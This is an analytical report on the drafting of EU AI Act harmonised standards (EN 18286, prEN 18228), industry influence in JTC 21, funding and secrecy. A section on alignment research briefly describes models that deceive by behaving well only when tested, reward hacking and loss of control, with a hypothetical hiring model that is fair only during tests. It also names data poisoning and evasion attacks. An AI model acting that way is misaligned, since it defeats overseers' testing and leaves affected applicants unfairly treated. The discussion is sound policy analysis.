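Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working properly, such as the software that triggers an airbag. The standard IEC 61508 sets four levels of reliability. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million. AI fits this approach badly because a camera system can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed.

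The Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. In its ethics guidelines of April 2019, the group gave no formula for risk and asked developers to consider even effects that are hard to predict or measure, such as effects on democracy.

In fundamental rights law, the main question is whether someone had a good enough reason to interfere with a right. A court can find a violation even if only one person suffered, and a benefit to everyone else may not excuse it. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) describes health and safety as the classic aims of this family of EU product laws and fundamental rights as an unprecedented addition. JTC 21 therefore had few models to copy. Its separate project on assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights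 was still at the pre-draft stage in October 2024, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights*.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The difference between the first two traditions explains why the European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act. That article requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that ensures they comply with the Act, while ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue goals it sets for itself.

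Researchers at the Joint Research Centre had described the same problem more generally in 2024. They wrote that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals.

Suppose an insurer's AI system underpays some claims, and the insurer expects few customers to notice. If the insurer measures risk by its own objectives, it could rate this risk as low. Under the Act's definition, the customers' losses count whether or not anyone complains.

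ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess the consequences of its AI for individuals and society, so this comparison is a little unfair. But the organisation can largely decide what to do with the results, and a certificate covers how it manages AI rather than the safety of a particular product. The Joint Research Centre still thought that some clauses were useful and that European standards could refer to them.

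The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the mismatch as the reason for requesting a new standard. But the Commission had already asked for a quality management standard in May 2023, seven months before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001. The ruling meant that JTC 21 could not meet that request by adopting the international standard.

The European Commission's new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lets JTC 21 base a harmonised standard on ISO or IEC work only if that work is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions, objectives and obligations, as well as EU values. The request also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so experts in a working group can no longer have the ISO 31000 definition adopted instead.

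### What EN 18286 does instead

EN 18286 is structured like other management standards but has a different purpose. The October 2025 draft, which went to public enquiry, has the usual sections on policy, responsibilities, staff competence, documents and internal review, but it defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. According to a note in the draft, this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality includes what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that satisfied employers but broke the AI Act would lack quality.

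The sources of the draft's definitions show how JTC 21 combined the traditions. Of its 55 definitions, 16 come from ISO's common template for management standards, eight from the AI Act, seven from prEN 18228, JTC 21's own draft on risk management, and five from SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989. None cites a research project. The drafters took terms such as "audit", "policy" and "top management" from the ISO template, but they took the definition of risk from prEN 18228, which defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

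They also extended harm beyond injury. In the draft, harm includes interference with fundamental rights, and it can be psychological, social or economic. When a company judges how severe a risk to rights is, it should consider:

- the nature and strength of the harm
- how many people and groups it affects
- whether anyone can put it right
- whether it affects children or others who are disproportionately at risk

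The draft gives no formula for combining these factors, and a note explains that severity need not be a number.

Under EN 18286, companies can meet the Act's technical requirements with harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or their own technical solutions. The draft's example of the last option is a maker of fall detectors that designs its own method after a detailed risk assessment. EN 18286 therefore organises the work of compliance but leaves much of the technical content to other texts.

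The most important of those texts is still unfinished. When JTC 21 sent the EN 18286 draft to enquiry, the standard that supplied its definition of risk was only a working draft. Germany's public enquiry on prEN 18228 ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and CEN has scheduled publication for March 2027.

The scope of prEN 18228 has changed during drafting. In February 2026, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) described a draft that explicitly considered the needs of vulnerable people, and said a revised scope was awaiting approval. An older scope statement also covered effects on organisations, the market and society. The May 2026 version, CEN's *AI Risk Management*, covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to organisations themselves. This brings the text closer to product safety,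 although JTC 21 has kept an annex on ISO 31000.

### What happened to the seven ethical requirements

The expert group's guidelines were voluntary and consisted mainly of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The next table traces each requirement through the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and the Commission's request.

| Expert group, 2019 | AI Act | Subject of the request | What changed |
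|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | Human oversight | Kept oversight, lost most of "agency" |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Kept, in four parts |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Datasets | Kept data quality, left privacy mostly to data protection law |
| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13 | Logging, information for users | Narrowed |
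| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 | None of its own | Narrowed to bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | None | Mostly dropped |
| Accountability | Articles 17 and 43 | Quality management, conformity assessment | Kept procedures, lost redress |

The requirements that an engineer can test or an auditor can inspect fared best. Robustness gained the most detail. Accountability became a set of documents and checks, but the request omits the group's call for redress (a way for people to get a bad outcome put right).

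The expert group wanted transparency so that people affected by a system could understand its decisions. Article 13 of the Act instead covers the information that providers give to deployers, the companies and authorities that use the system. The Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but the Commission did not request a standard for that right.

The 2025 version of the request is less detailed on fairness than the 2023 version. Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out in *Standardised bias?* that the 2023 version called for procedures to deal with bias and "potential for proxy discrimination". Proxy discrimination happens when a system uses something like a postcode that stands in for ethnic origin. The 2025 version instead requires the standards to cover everything in Article 10. That article still obliges providers to look for biases that could lead to illegal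 discrimination, but the request no longer mentions proxy discrimination explicitly to the drafters.

The omission of societal well-being is harder to make up for elsewhere. If most employers in a city buy the same hiring tool, someone it wrongly rejects could lose access to most local jobs. A provider that assesses one product for one purpose could easily miss this. None of the ten subjects is about effects on society as a whole, although the request names democracy and environmental protection among the interests that standards should protect, and the EN 18286 draft has a section on environmental sustainability.

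### A hiring tool under each tradition

CEN-CENELEC names hiring as a key example of a high-risk use of AI. Suppose a company sells a tool that screens 10,000 job applicants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. The tool wrongly rejects 3% of group A and 6% of group B.

- Group A: 0.03 × 8,000 = 240 people
- Group B: 0.06 × 2,000 = 120 people
- Together: 360 people, or 3.6% of all applicants

The overall rate is close to group A's because four in five applicants belong to that group. The overall rate can fall even while the gap between the groups grows. If the company improves the tool only for group A, and cuts that group's rate to 2%, the total falls to 160 + 120 = 280 people, or 2.8%. Group B's rate is then three times group A's instead of twice.

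Under ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, the company would set its own objective, such as an error rate below 4%, and check its results against it. An error rate of 3.6% would meet that objective. The standard also requires the company to assess consequences for individuals and groups, which should reveal the gap, but the company's own policy would largely determine whether it had to close the gap.

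**Product safety.** Under CEN's draft standard prEN 18228, the company would treat wrongful rejection as a harm, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk. The draft requires providers to set these criteria but specifies no acceptable level. If the company accepted a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5%, the tool would pass on its overall rate but fail for group B. With a limit of 7%, it would pass for both groups.

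If the tool fails, the AI Act sets the order of remedies. The company should first try to remove the problem through design, perhaps by retraining the tool on better data about group B. If that lowers group B's rate to 3%, 60 fewer people lose out, and the total falls to 300. For any remaining risk, the company should add controls, such as a recruiter who reviews rejections, and give employers information and training.

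The company also needs enough data to see the problem. A test on 200 typical applicants would include about 40 from group B, and the tool would wrongly reject only two or three of them. One more or one fewer would change the group's wrongful rejection rate by 2.5 percentage points. The draft standard on datasets is relevant here because of its planned measures of representativeness.

The **functional safety** tradition would require very little, since the tool controls no machine that could injure anyone. Its engineers might still suggest a safe fallback, so that if the tool crashes or can't read an application, the application goes to a recruiter instead of being rejected.

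**Ethics.** Under the expert group's guidelines, the company would consult people from group B during design, explain rejections to applicants and offer them a way to challenge the result. The guidelines are voluntary, so they don't legally require a company to do any of this.

From a fundamental rights perspective, the double rate may be indirect discrimination if the groups differ by sex or ethnic origin. EU law allows indirect discrimination only if the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A low overall error rate wouldn't be enough to show that the practice meets these conditions.

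The severity factors in the EN 18286 draft don't settle which group comes first either. Group A has twice as many wrongly rejected people, so it comes first if the company looks at the number affected, while Group B comes first if the company looks at who is disproportionately at risk. Two honest companies could weigh these factors differently and both follow the text. But if the tool breaches legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, the draft follows the Act in classing this as a "serious incident", the same category as a death, and requires the provider to have a procedure for reporting it.

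A company that follows the AI Act standards would mainly do product safety work, with some added work on fundamental rights. It would usually also assess its own conformity, because the Act lets providers of hiring tools do so without an outside auditor.

### Can a standard settle a question of value?

Davis and Schmidt argue that bias and fairness are contested ideas, even among technical experts, and that their meaning depends on the situation. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, but if they seek agreement among people with opposing interests, they may never find it. The resulting text could be too vague to help anyone or too rigid to suit the many uses of AI. Davis and Schmidt also observe that the two documents on data and bias that JTC 21 had approved by mid-2025 do not directly address the nature of bias.

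The hiring example supports part of this argument, because even the choice of measurement involves values. The error rates so far have been shares of all applicants, and by that measure group B fares twice as badly as group A. But suppose that 2,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B were qualified for the job. The tool then wrongly rejected 240 qualified people in group A and 120 in group B, which is 12% of each, so the groups fare equally when only qualified applicants are counted. Statistics can't determine which measure an employer should use to treat its applicants fairly.

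Ho-Dac takes the opposite view. She argues that many of the dangers of high-risk AI are dangers to fundamental rights, so a standard for reducing them has to deal with rights. In her view, the EU's legislators keep their role because harmonised standards support the law and cannot replace it. Engineers can also learn from the standards what the law's broad terms involve. She accepts that some criticisms of the process are valid, including the lack of democratic debate over standards. She wrote as a volunteer member of AFNOR's AI committee, so she knew the work firsthand but also had a reason to think it worthwhile.

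Ho-Dac's position implies that standards would set procedures and measurements, while the law would settle the values. A standard could require the hiring company to report both error rates for each group, explain which one it relied on, and consult an equality body, without a committee of engineers having to define fairness. In its advice on risk management, the Joint Research Centre similarly wanted clear requirements for processes, outcomes and testing, without a fixed remedy for every system.

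The drafts adopt only part of this approach. Under the EN 18286 draft, verification "can include" consulting affected people and the bodies that enforce fundamental rights. Its annex on consultation is informative, so a company can follow the standard without doing what the annex describes.

A bigger difficulty is that the law often doesn't settle the value either. The AI Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no figure. The European Commission's checklist for assessing standards discourages drafters from interpreting legal requirements. The Commission has told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard fits the law. prEN 18228 also leaves the acceptable level open, so the company that sells the hiring tool chooses between 5% and 7%.

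That company would face some limits. Its criteria must be objective, and CEN's draft has annexes on the evidence behind them and on acceptable interference with fundamental rights. A court could later find that the tool discriminates, whatever the company's file contains. But once the Official Journal cites the standard, the authority has to show that the company fell short. Davis and Schmidt's concern about legitimacy therefore applies more to the provider than to the committee, since the provider makes the decision with far less scrutiny.

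The 2025 request asks CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection. That expertise may improve the annexes and examples, but it can't supply a number that legislators chose not to give.

### Where ideas from alignment research appear

Alignment researchers worry about capable models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a model might deceive people, for example by behaving well only when it recognises a test. It might also act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop, which researchers call loss of control.

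None of the 55 definitions in the EN 18286 draft covers either problem, and neither appears in the clause headings of prEN 18228. They would fit most naturally in the prEN 18228 annex of example hazards. That annex is informative, so listing deception there would help providers think of it but would not by itself require anyone to test for it.

Some related ideas have reached published standards. SC 42's ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, covers controllability, meaning whether a person or another system can intervene in an AI system and take over. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, and JTC 21 is drafting a standard on human oversight. These texts cover the means of control but don't provide a test for whether a model works around its overseers.

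ISO/IEC TR 5469, SC 42's report on functional safety and AI, discusses reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. This is probably the clearest example of an alignment concept in a document published by these committees, although the document is a technical report rather than a standard.

Research on attacks against AI is better represented in the standards. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers measures against weaknesses specific to AI. The Joint Research Centre's list of weaknesses that such a standard should address includes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model evasion, in which an attacker designs an input to fool the system. It helped that Article 15 of the Act names these attacks. Security engineers were also used to planning for hostile outsiders, whereas most product safety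 work has no equivalent of a model that misleads its own developer.

Much of the gap exists because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems but not the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Act's introductory recitals mention problems of control and "alignment with human intent" only as a risk of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary GPAI Code of Practice addresses loss of control for those models.

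Under the request, standards should also reflect the "state of the art", defined as what people in the field accept as good practice. This need not include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". The definition protects companies from having to follow every new paper. It also means that a research consortium with a promising test for deception would have to persuade the field to use it before persuading the committee.

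In practice, high-risk systems and general-purpose models can overlap. The Joint Research Centre expects the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model, and a hiring tool could easily be one. If its model detected when it was being tested and treated the two groups equally only then, the company would record a 3% error rate for both and conclude that the tool was fair.

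EN 18286 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, which might reveal the difference. This would be difficult for a hiring tool, because an employer can see when someone it hired does badly but rarely finds out that someone it rejected would have done well.

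## How does industry participation change the outcome?

Companies have more time and money for AI standards than universities or charities, and they hold most of the seats in several national committees. But the large technology companies lost the best-documented dispute in JTC 21, which was over whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act. Research consortia don't reliably offset industry influence, because companies belong to many of them too.

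### Two counts of the same committee

*Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has the most detailed public count of JTC 21's members. The group found 143 people who appeared to be involved in the committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society organizations. Companies and consultancies together accounted for 55%.

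The European Commission has given two different answers about whether industry holds the majority of experts in JTC 21. In a written response quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's report, it acknowledged that industry still did. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness task group had launched in March 2025. The committee is unlikely to have changed that much in two months, so the difference probably comes from how each side counted.

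| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Inclusiveness task group |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Method | Online searches, mostly on LinkedIn | Questionnaire to committee members and experts |
| People covered | 143 | The Commission gives no number |
| Consultants | Added to companies | Possibly among the "independents" |
| Result | 55% companies and consultancies | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |

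Both methods could be biased. Consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect this bias, which seems too optimistic. The questionnaire may have been biased the other way. According to ETUC (2025), whose representative leads the task group, it asked about nationality, gender and the interests people represented, so people who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer.

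Whether consultants count as industry could explain most of the disagreement. If they don't, 54 of the 143 people, or 38%, worked for industry. Consultants, academics and civil society add up to 60 people. If at least 12 of the remaining 29 came from public authorities or worked independently, all these groups together would make up more than half, as the Commission reported.

A consultant's independence depends on who pays them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee, and consultants don't have to declare their clients. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. But very small consultancies also take part, and some rely on StandICT.eu fellowships to do so.

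The count also missed some members, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. If the total was exactly 200 and all 143 people counted were members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. The LinkedIn data therefore can't establish that industry had a majority in JTC 21.

The evidence is firmer for the national mirror committees, because a few national bodies publish their members. Corporate Europe Observatory counted three of them.

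| Mirror committee | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | More than half of 89 members | About 20% | 2 members |
| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the list |

These committees also matter more for the final decision, because they determine each country's vote. All three committees have an industry majority and very few members from civil society. However, three of 34 countries is a small sample, and the bodies that publish their member lists may not be typical.

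### How companies use their seats

A standards committee can have many members but only a few who write the standards. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that about 20 people followed the AI standards and at most five wrote them. The group interviewed more than ten people active in the field, several of them anonymously. Its campaigning aim may have affected whom it approached and what it quoted. But Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, agreed on the record that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups.

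Time is probably industry's biggest advantage. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described collecting feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job. ETUC reported that the workload grew so heavy that JTC 21 issued a paper on managing experts' stress in March 2025, along with advice on running meetings with many participants. A company can pay an engineer to do this work all year, while the largest StandICT.eu fellowship pays for about 22 days.

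Companies can also supply the initial text of a standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on a topic such as testing for bias can submit it. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. A research project could also submit its method, but only if the method is ready when the call goes out.

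Many JTC 21 drafts built on texts that SC 42 had already written. In autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to international ones. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM. A Huawei vice-president chaired SC 42. Editors can't write whatever they like, but everyone else has to argue for changes to the editors' text.

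International texts also tend to be less strict. An expert who worked in both committees said that lobbying had often kept SC 42's provisions as recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. Only requirements help to give presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so a European committee that adopts such a text may still have to change many of its clauses from "should" to "shall".

Civil society has less access to this earlier stage. The Annex III organisations can join any CEN-CENELEC committee automatically, but not an ISO one. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts in JTC 21 would put off a question because SC 42 was going to discuss it. Anyone without a seat in SC 42 then missed the discussion.

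A multinational can also join the national body in every country where it has a branch. In one anonymous expert's account, people from seven countries raised their hands to express very similar opinions, and it then emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert defend a comment by a company colleague in another country's delegation.

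These seats could affect votes as well as discussions. Because approval depends partly on population, a few of the largest countries can block a draft. A company could help bring this about without a majority in those countries' mirror committees by persuading enough other members that the draft was unworkable, which is easier if few members have read it closely.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In February 2024 the Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary at the company's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. A head of delegation must present the position the country has agreed, so the post doesn't give Microsoft a vote, but its holder has some choice over which points to press and how hard.

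Consensus favours participants who can stay involved over many meetings. In standards bodies, consensus means that no important group still opposes the text on a matter of substance, so a determined minority can win concessions or at least take up time. By late 2025 the working group on risk management had more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, according to the December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Civil society can use this rule too, and the non-profit experts in JTC 21 say they have improved the drafts by being very active. But they need someone to defend each objection over successive meetings.

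### What changed in the drafts

If these advantages were decisive, ISO/IEC 42001 would probably have become the quality management standard for the AI Act. The expert who worked in both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

Other experts objected that it did not fit the Act, and the Commission agreed. The group eventually decided to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest. This work produced EN 18286. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

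The companies still benefit in part, because EN 18286 has the familiar structure of an ISO management standard, and a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse some of its procedures. According to ETUC, CEN and CENELEC opened an enquiry in November 2025 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. Adoption would give it more standing in Europe, but not the legal effect of EN 18286.

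The definition of risk followed a similar course. The same expert said the ISO definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights", and that nobody in SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 had to write standards for a law. The Commission's 2025 request then required a definition based on harm.

In both disputes, the AI Act supported the critics, and the Commission could refuse to cite the resulting standard. The Commission's power to refuse seems to have mattered more than the number of company experts involved. It also affected the cybersecurity standard, which the drafting team began to rewrite comprehensively after the Commission reviewed a working draft in 2025 and listed the improvements needed. No company or research project is known to have caused a change on that scale.

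The Commission's power is weaker where the Act is vague. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards on best practice to enforceable requirements. The lack of a fixed limit on acceptable risk suits companies with this preference. But the Act sets no such limit either, so the committee might have reached the same result without lobbying.

Working Group 2 set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. A catalogue could have helped small providers notice hazards they had not encountered before. Large companies are more likely to have such lists already, so they lose less from the omission, regardless of who proposed it.

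A few interviewees suspected that large companies deliberately delayed JTC 21 to keep the work at international level, but there is no direct evidence of this. A post on the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith gives more ordinary reasons for the delay: the standards are complex, the committee is unusually large and diverse, and some areas have no established practice to write down. It adds that revising a European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Providers of high-risk systems benefited from the delay because the EU postponed their obligations, but that doesn't show they caused it.

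### The case for industry

The European Commission defends industry's central role on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people and that companies are the main users of those specifications. An engineer who has run a hiring tool knows which events the software can log, how often the model changes, and whether a proposed test takes an hour or a month. A committee without that knowledge could easily write a requirement that nobody can meet.

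The Commission also rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. A weaker rule that only required experts to name their employers and clients would avoid that problem.

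Companies also differ in their interests. Of the company representatives Corporate Europe Observatory identified, more than half worked for European firms, in sectors such as telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity, and nearly a quarter worked for US companies. Most of the European firms had only one representative. DEKRA, which sells testing and certification, has more to gain than a software company from requirements that an auditor can check. On 14 October 2025, the companies and their critics in Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286, according to the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

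JTC 21 also had too few technical experts. At the committee's November 2025 plenary, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A month later, ETUC reported that the draft on datasets still needed more contributions. Universities study data quality extensively, and the Joint Research Centre had already held a workshop on it. A lack of paid time may have hindered researchers who wanted to influence that draft more than corporate opposition did.

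The argument from expertise is less convincing for fundamental rights. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, whose work Corporate Europe Observatory cites, observed that harmonised standards had not covered these rights before the AI Act. Knowing how to measure a hiring tool's errors doesn't give a vendor's engineer any special authority to decide what is fair, and the vendor has a financial interest in the answer.

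### Money and posts for other interests

The EU funds the four Annex III organisations to counterbalance industry. The next table lists their average annual grants and their roles in JTC 21, as the European Commission described them to the Ombudsman.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes Working Group 2 |
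| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

The total is about €4.2 million a year, but it has to cover all their work on standards. ETUC's representatives, for example, also deal with face masks, hairdressers' gloves and wind turbines. In CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of training slides, ETUC reports having the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards and about 14 to 17 experts in committees. Before joining a committee, it asks whether it has the resources to stay for several years.

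ETUC calls the system "pay to play". A company that must follow a standard to sell its product can recover the cost of helping to write it through sales, but a trade union has no product sales to cover that cost. The Commission found that EU funding offsets most of the Annex III organisations' costs, but acknowledged that long projects and a lack of standards skills still make their work difficult.

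In working groups, the Annex III organisations have the same rights as other experts. They attend technical committees as observers and can submit a favourable or unfavourable opinion when a draft goes to a vote. National bodies can see the opinion while voting, but it doesn't count towards the result. ETUC considers this right "nice to have", with "limited teeth", and rarely uses it. To influence the votes, it would need people in the mirror committees, but it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 countries.

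Private foundations have paid for some of this national work. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund supported a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, according to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*. The Mercator Foundation funded a project by ANEC and BEUC from 2022 to 2024. Other non-profit groups join national delegations directly. People from SaferAI, for example, attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary as members of their countries' delegations. Unlike observers, they had a say in national positions.

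The strongest post held by an Annex III organisation is probably Small Business Standards' convenorship of Working Group 2, which wrote EN 18286. The convenor runs the discussion and judges when the group has reached consensus. But small firms are also part of industry, so the post offsets the influence of large companies more than that of industry as a whole. Small Business Standards may oppose Microsoft over a process that only a large legal department could manage, but agree with Microsoft that providers should have less to document.

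### Companies in research consortia

Research grants don't necessarily put more academics on standards committees. Most founders of France's Confiance.ai were companies, and firms that sell audits helped write the voluntary standard from Germany's MISSION KI.

StandICT.eu's fellowships, which pay individuals rather than consortia, follow the same pattern. In the 2023 to 2025 edition, small firms and IT consultancies or developers employed 194 of the 342 fellows, or 57%. That is close to the 55% that Corporate Europe Observatory found for companies and consultancies in JTC 21, but the mix differs because large companies receive very few fellowships. EU money mainly helps small companies and consultants, and to a lesser extent universities, take part in standards work alongside large companies.

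Company partners provide real products to test on, but they can limit what the consortium proposes. If a bank supplies a project's data, the researchers may hesitate to recommend a fairness test that the bank's system would fail. The consortium might never propose the test, so the standards committee's records would contain no disagreement about it.

University researchers join a committee as national experts, so they can still support a requirement that a company partner dislikes. Whether they do probably depends on how much they need the company for the next project.

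### The October 2025 shortcut

After JTC 21 missed two deadlines, the Technical Boards that oversee CEN's and CENELEC's work postponed new proposals on 30 September 2025 unless they were directly linked to the Commission's request. Working groups first had to deal with the public comments on the standards the Commission had ordered. A research consortium that wanted to propose a different AI standard therefore had to wait.

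Two weeks later, between 14 and 16 October, the Boards agreed on a more controversial package. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they shortened the procedure that followed. The table, based on CEN-CENELEC's announcement, compares these changes with the usual process.

| Stage | Usual process | October 2025 package |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the draft | The whole working group | A small group of experts who are already active |
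| Working group's role | Writes and agrees the text | Receives it for information and final comments |
| Public enquiry | Open to everyone | Open to everyone |
| Comments from the enquiry | The committee considers them before publication | Left for the next version if there is no final vote |
| Final vote | Normally required | Skipped if the enquiry vote is positive |

Leaders of several of the AI standards wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the consensus process. They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the basic principles of standardisation (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the decision was exceptional and necessary to deliver the standards on time (MLex, *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say*, 2025).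 They also said they had consulted the Annex III organisations.

The project leaders' objections had merit, although they also had their own positions to protect, since the package moved control of some drafts to another group. Choosing only people who were already active favours those whose employers give them time to take part. Skipping the final vote also removes one of the two chances an Annex III organisation has to submit an opinion, and a consumer group whose comment is deferred to the next version may wait years.

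A small drafting group reduces the advantage of having many experts. A company with experts in seven delegations gains little from them if the group has room for only one. The effect on industry's influence depends on who joined the group, and CEN and CENELEC did not name the members in their announcement.

JTC 21's chair responded to the objections by working with the convenors and project leaders on a plan to carry out the package. ETUC reported that the plan took the experts' concerns into account. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November plenary in Copenhagen, where the committee presented a new calendar. The calendar still included strictly limited time for resolving comments, so the chair's plan may have softened the original decision. The Commission supported the faster procedure and promised to assess each requested standard before its public enquiry,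 which would reveal legal problems earlier.

The package was due in the last quarter of 2026, and most of the standards have missed that target. EN 18286 was ready in July, but Working Group 2 had agreed the draft on the day the Boards' meeting began, so the small drafting group can't take credit for that text. Accuracy and robustness were due to go to enquiry together in February 2026, but robustness did not become a separate project until August. Working Group 2 hoped to finish its risk management draft by mid-December 2025, but CEN now plans to publish the standard in March 2027.

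## Can outsiders see who wrote what?

Outsiders can read a draft standard once it reaches public enquiry, and they can buy the finished text. CEN and CENELEC keep the authors' names, their employers and the record of their arguments internal. EU court rulings have given the public access to finished harmonised standards, but not to the papers behind them. A law that the Commission proposed in October 2026 would require standards bodies to publish who took part in developing each standard.

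### What the rules keep inside

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in their work. A code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting, forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes. Participants can still disclose their own role, as many StandICT.eu fellows have.

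JTC 21 keeps its papers on an online platform that requires a personal login. The member list there gives each expert's contact details and the national body that appointed them, but not their employer. Even an insider can't use it to tell whether a colleague works for a university or a software company, let alone whether an EU grant pays for their time.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* (2025) cites data protection and copyright as the reasons for withholding the minutes and the list. It advises anyone interested to join through their national body. A historian of the AI Act standards could join and read everything, but would be bound by the same rules and could publish little of it.

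To trace research into a clause, an outsider would need most of the following.

| Evidence | Who has it | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text a project submitted | The project and the committee | Only if the project publishes it |
| The expert's link to the project | The expert and the funder | Only if one of them discloses it |
| Drafts before and after the submission | Registered experts | Not before the public enquiry |
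| Minutes of the discussion | Registered experts | No |
| The enquiry draft | National standards bodies | Yes |
| The finished standard | National standards bodies | Yes, usually for a price |

A research consortium could supply the first two items itself. Under the copyright policy, contributors give CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their text, but may keep using it if this doesn't interfere with exploiting the common work. A project could therefore probably publish its submission with a date, and readers could compare it with the standard years later. No consortium is known to have done this for an AI Act draft.

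Secrecy can also make public money look more important than it was. StandICT.eu publishes the names and topics of its fellows, while companies have no duty to list the employees they send. A search for who wrote the AI Act standards therefore turns up the publicly funded contributors first.

CEN and CENELEC say they have told the public more about JTC 21 than is usual for other standards. The committee has a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These help people follow each draft's progress, but are little help in finding out who proposed a particular clause. The results of the committee's questionnaire on whose interests its experts represent are also on the closed platform, which makes it harder to settle disputes over counts of its members.

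### Two rulings about finished standards

The legal argument for more openness starts with *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. The Court also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that final drafts comply with the law before citing them.

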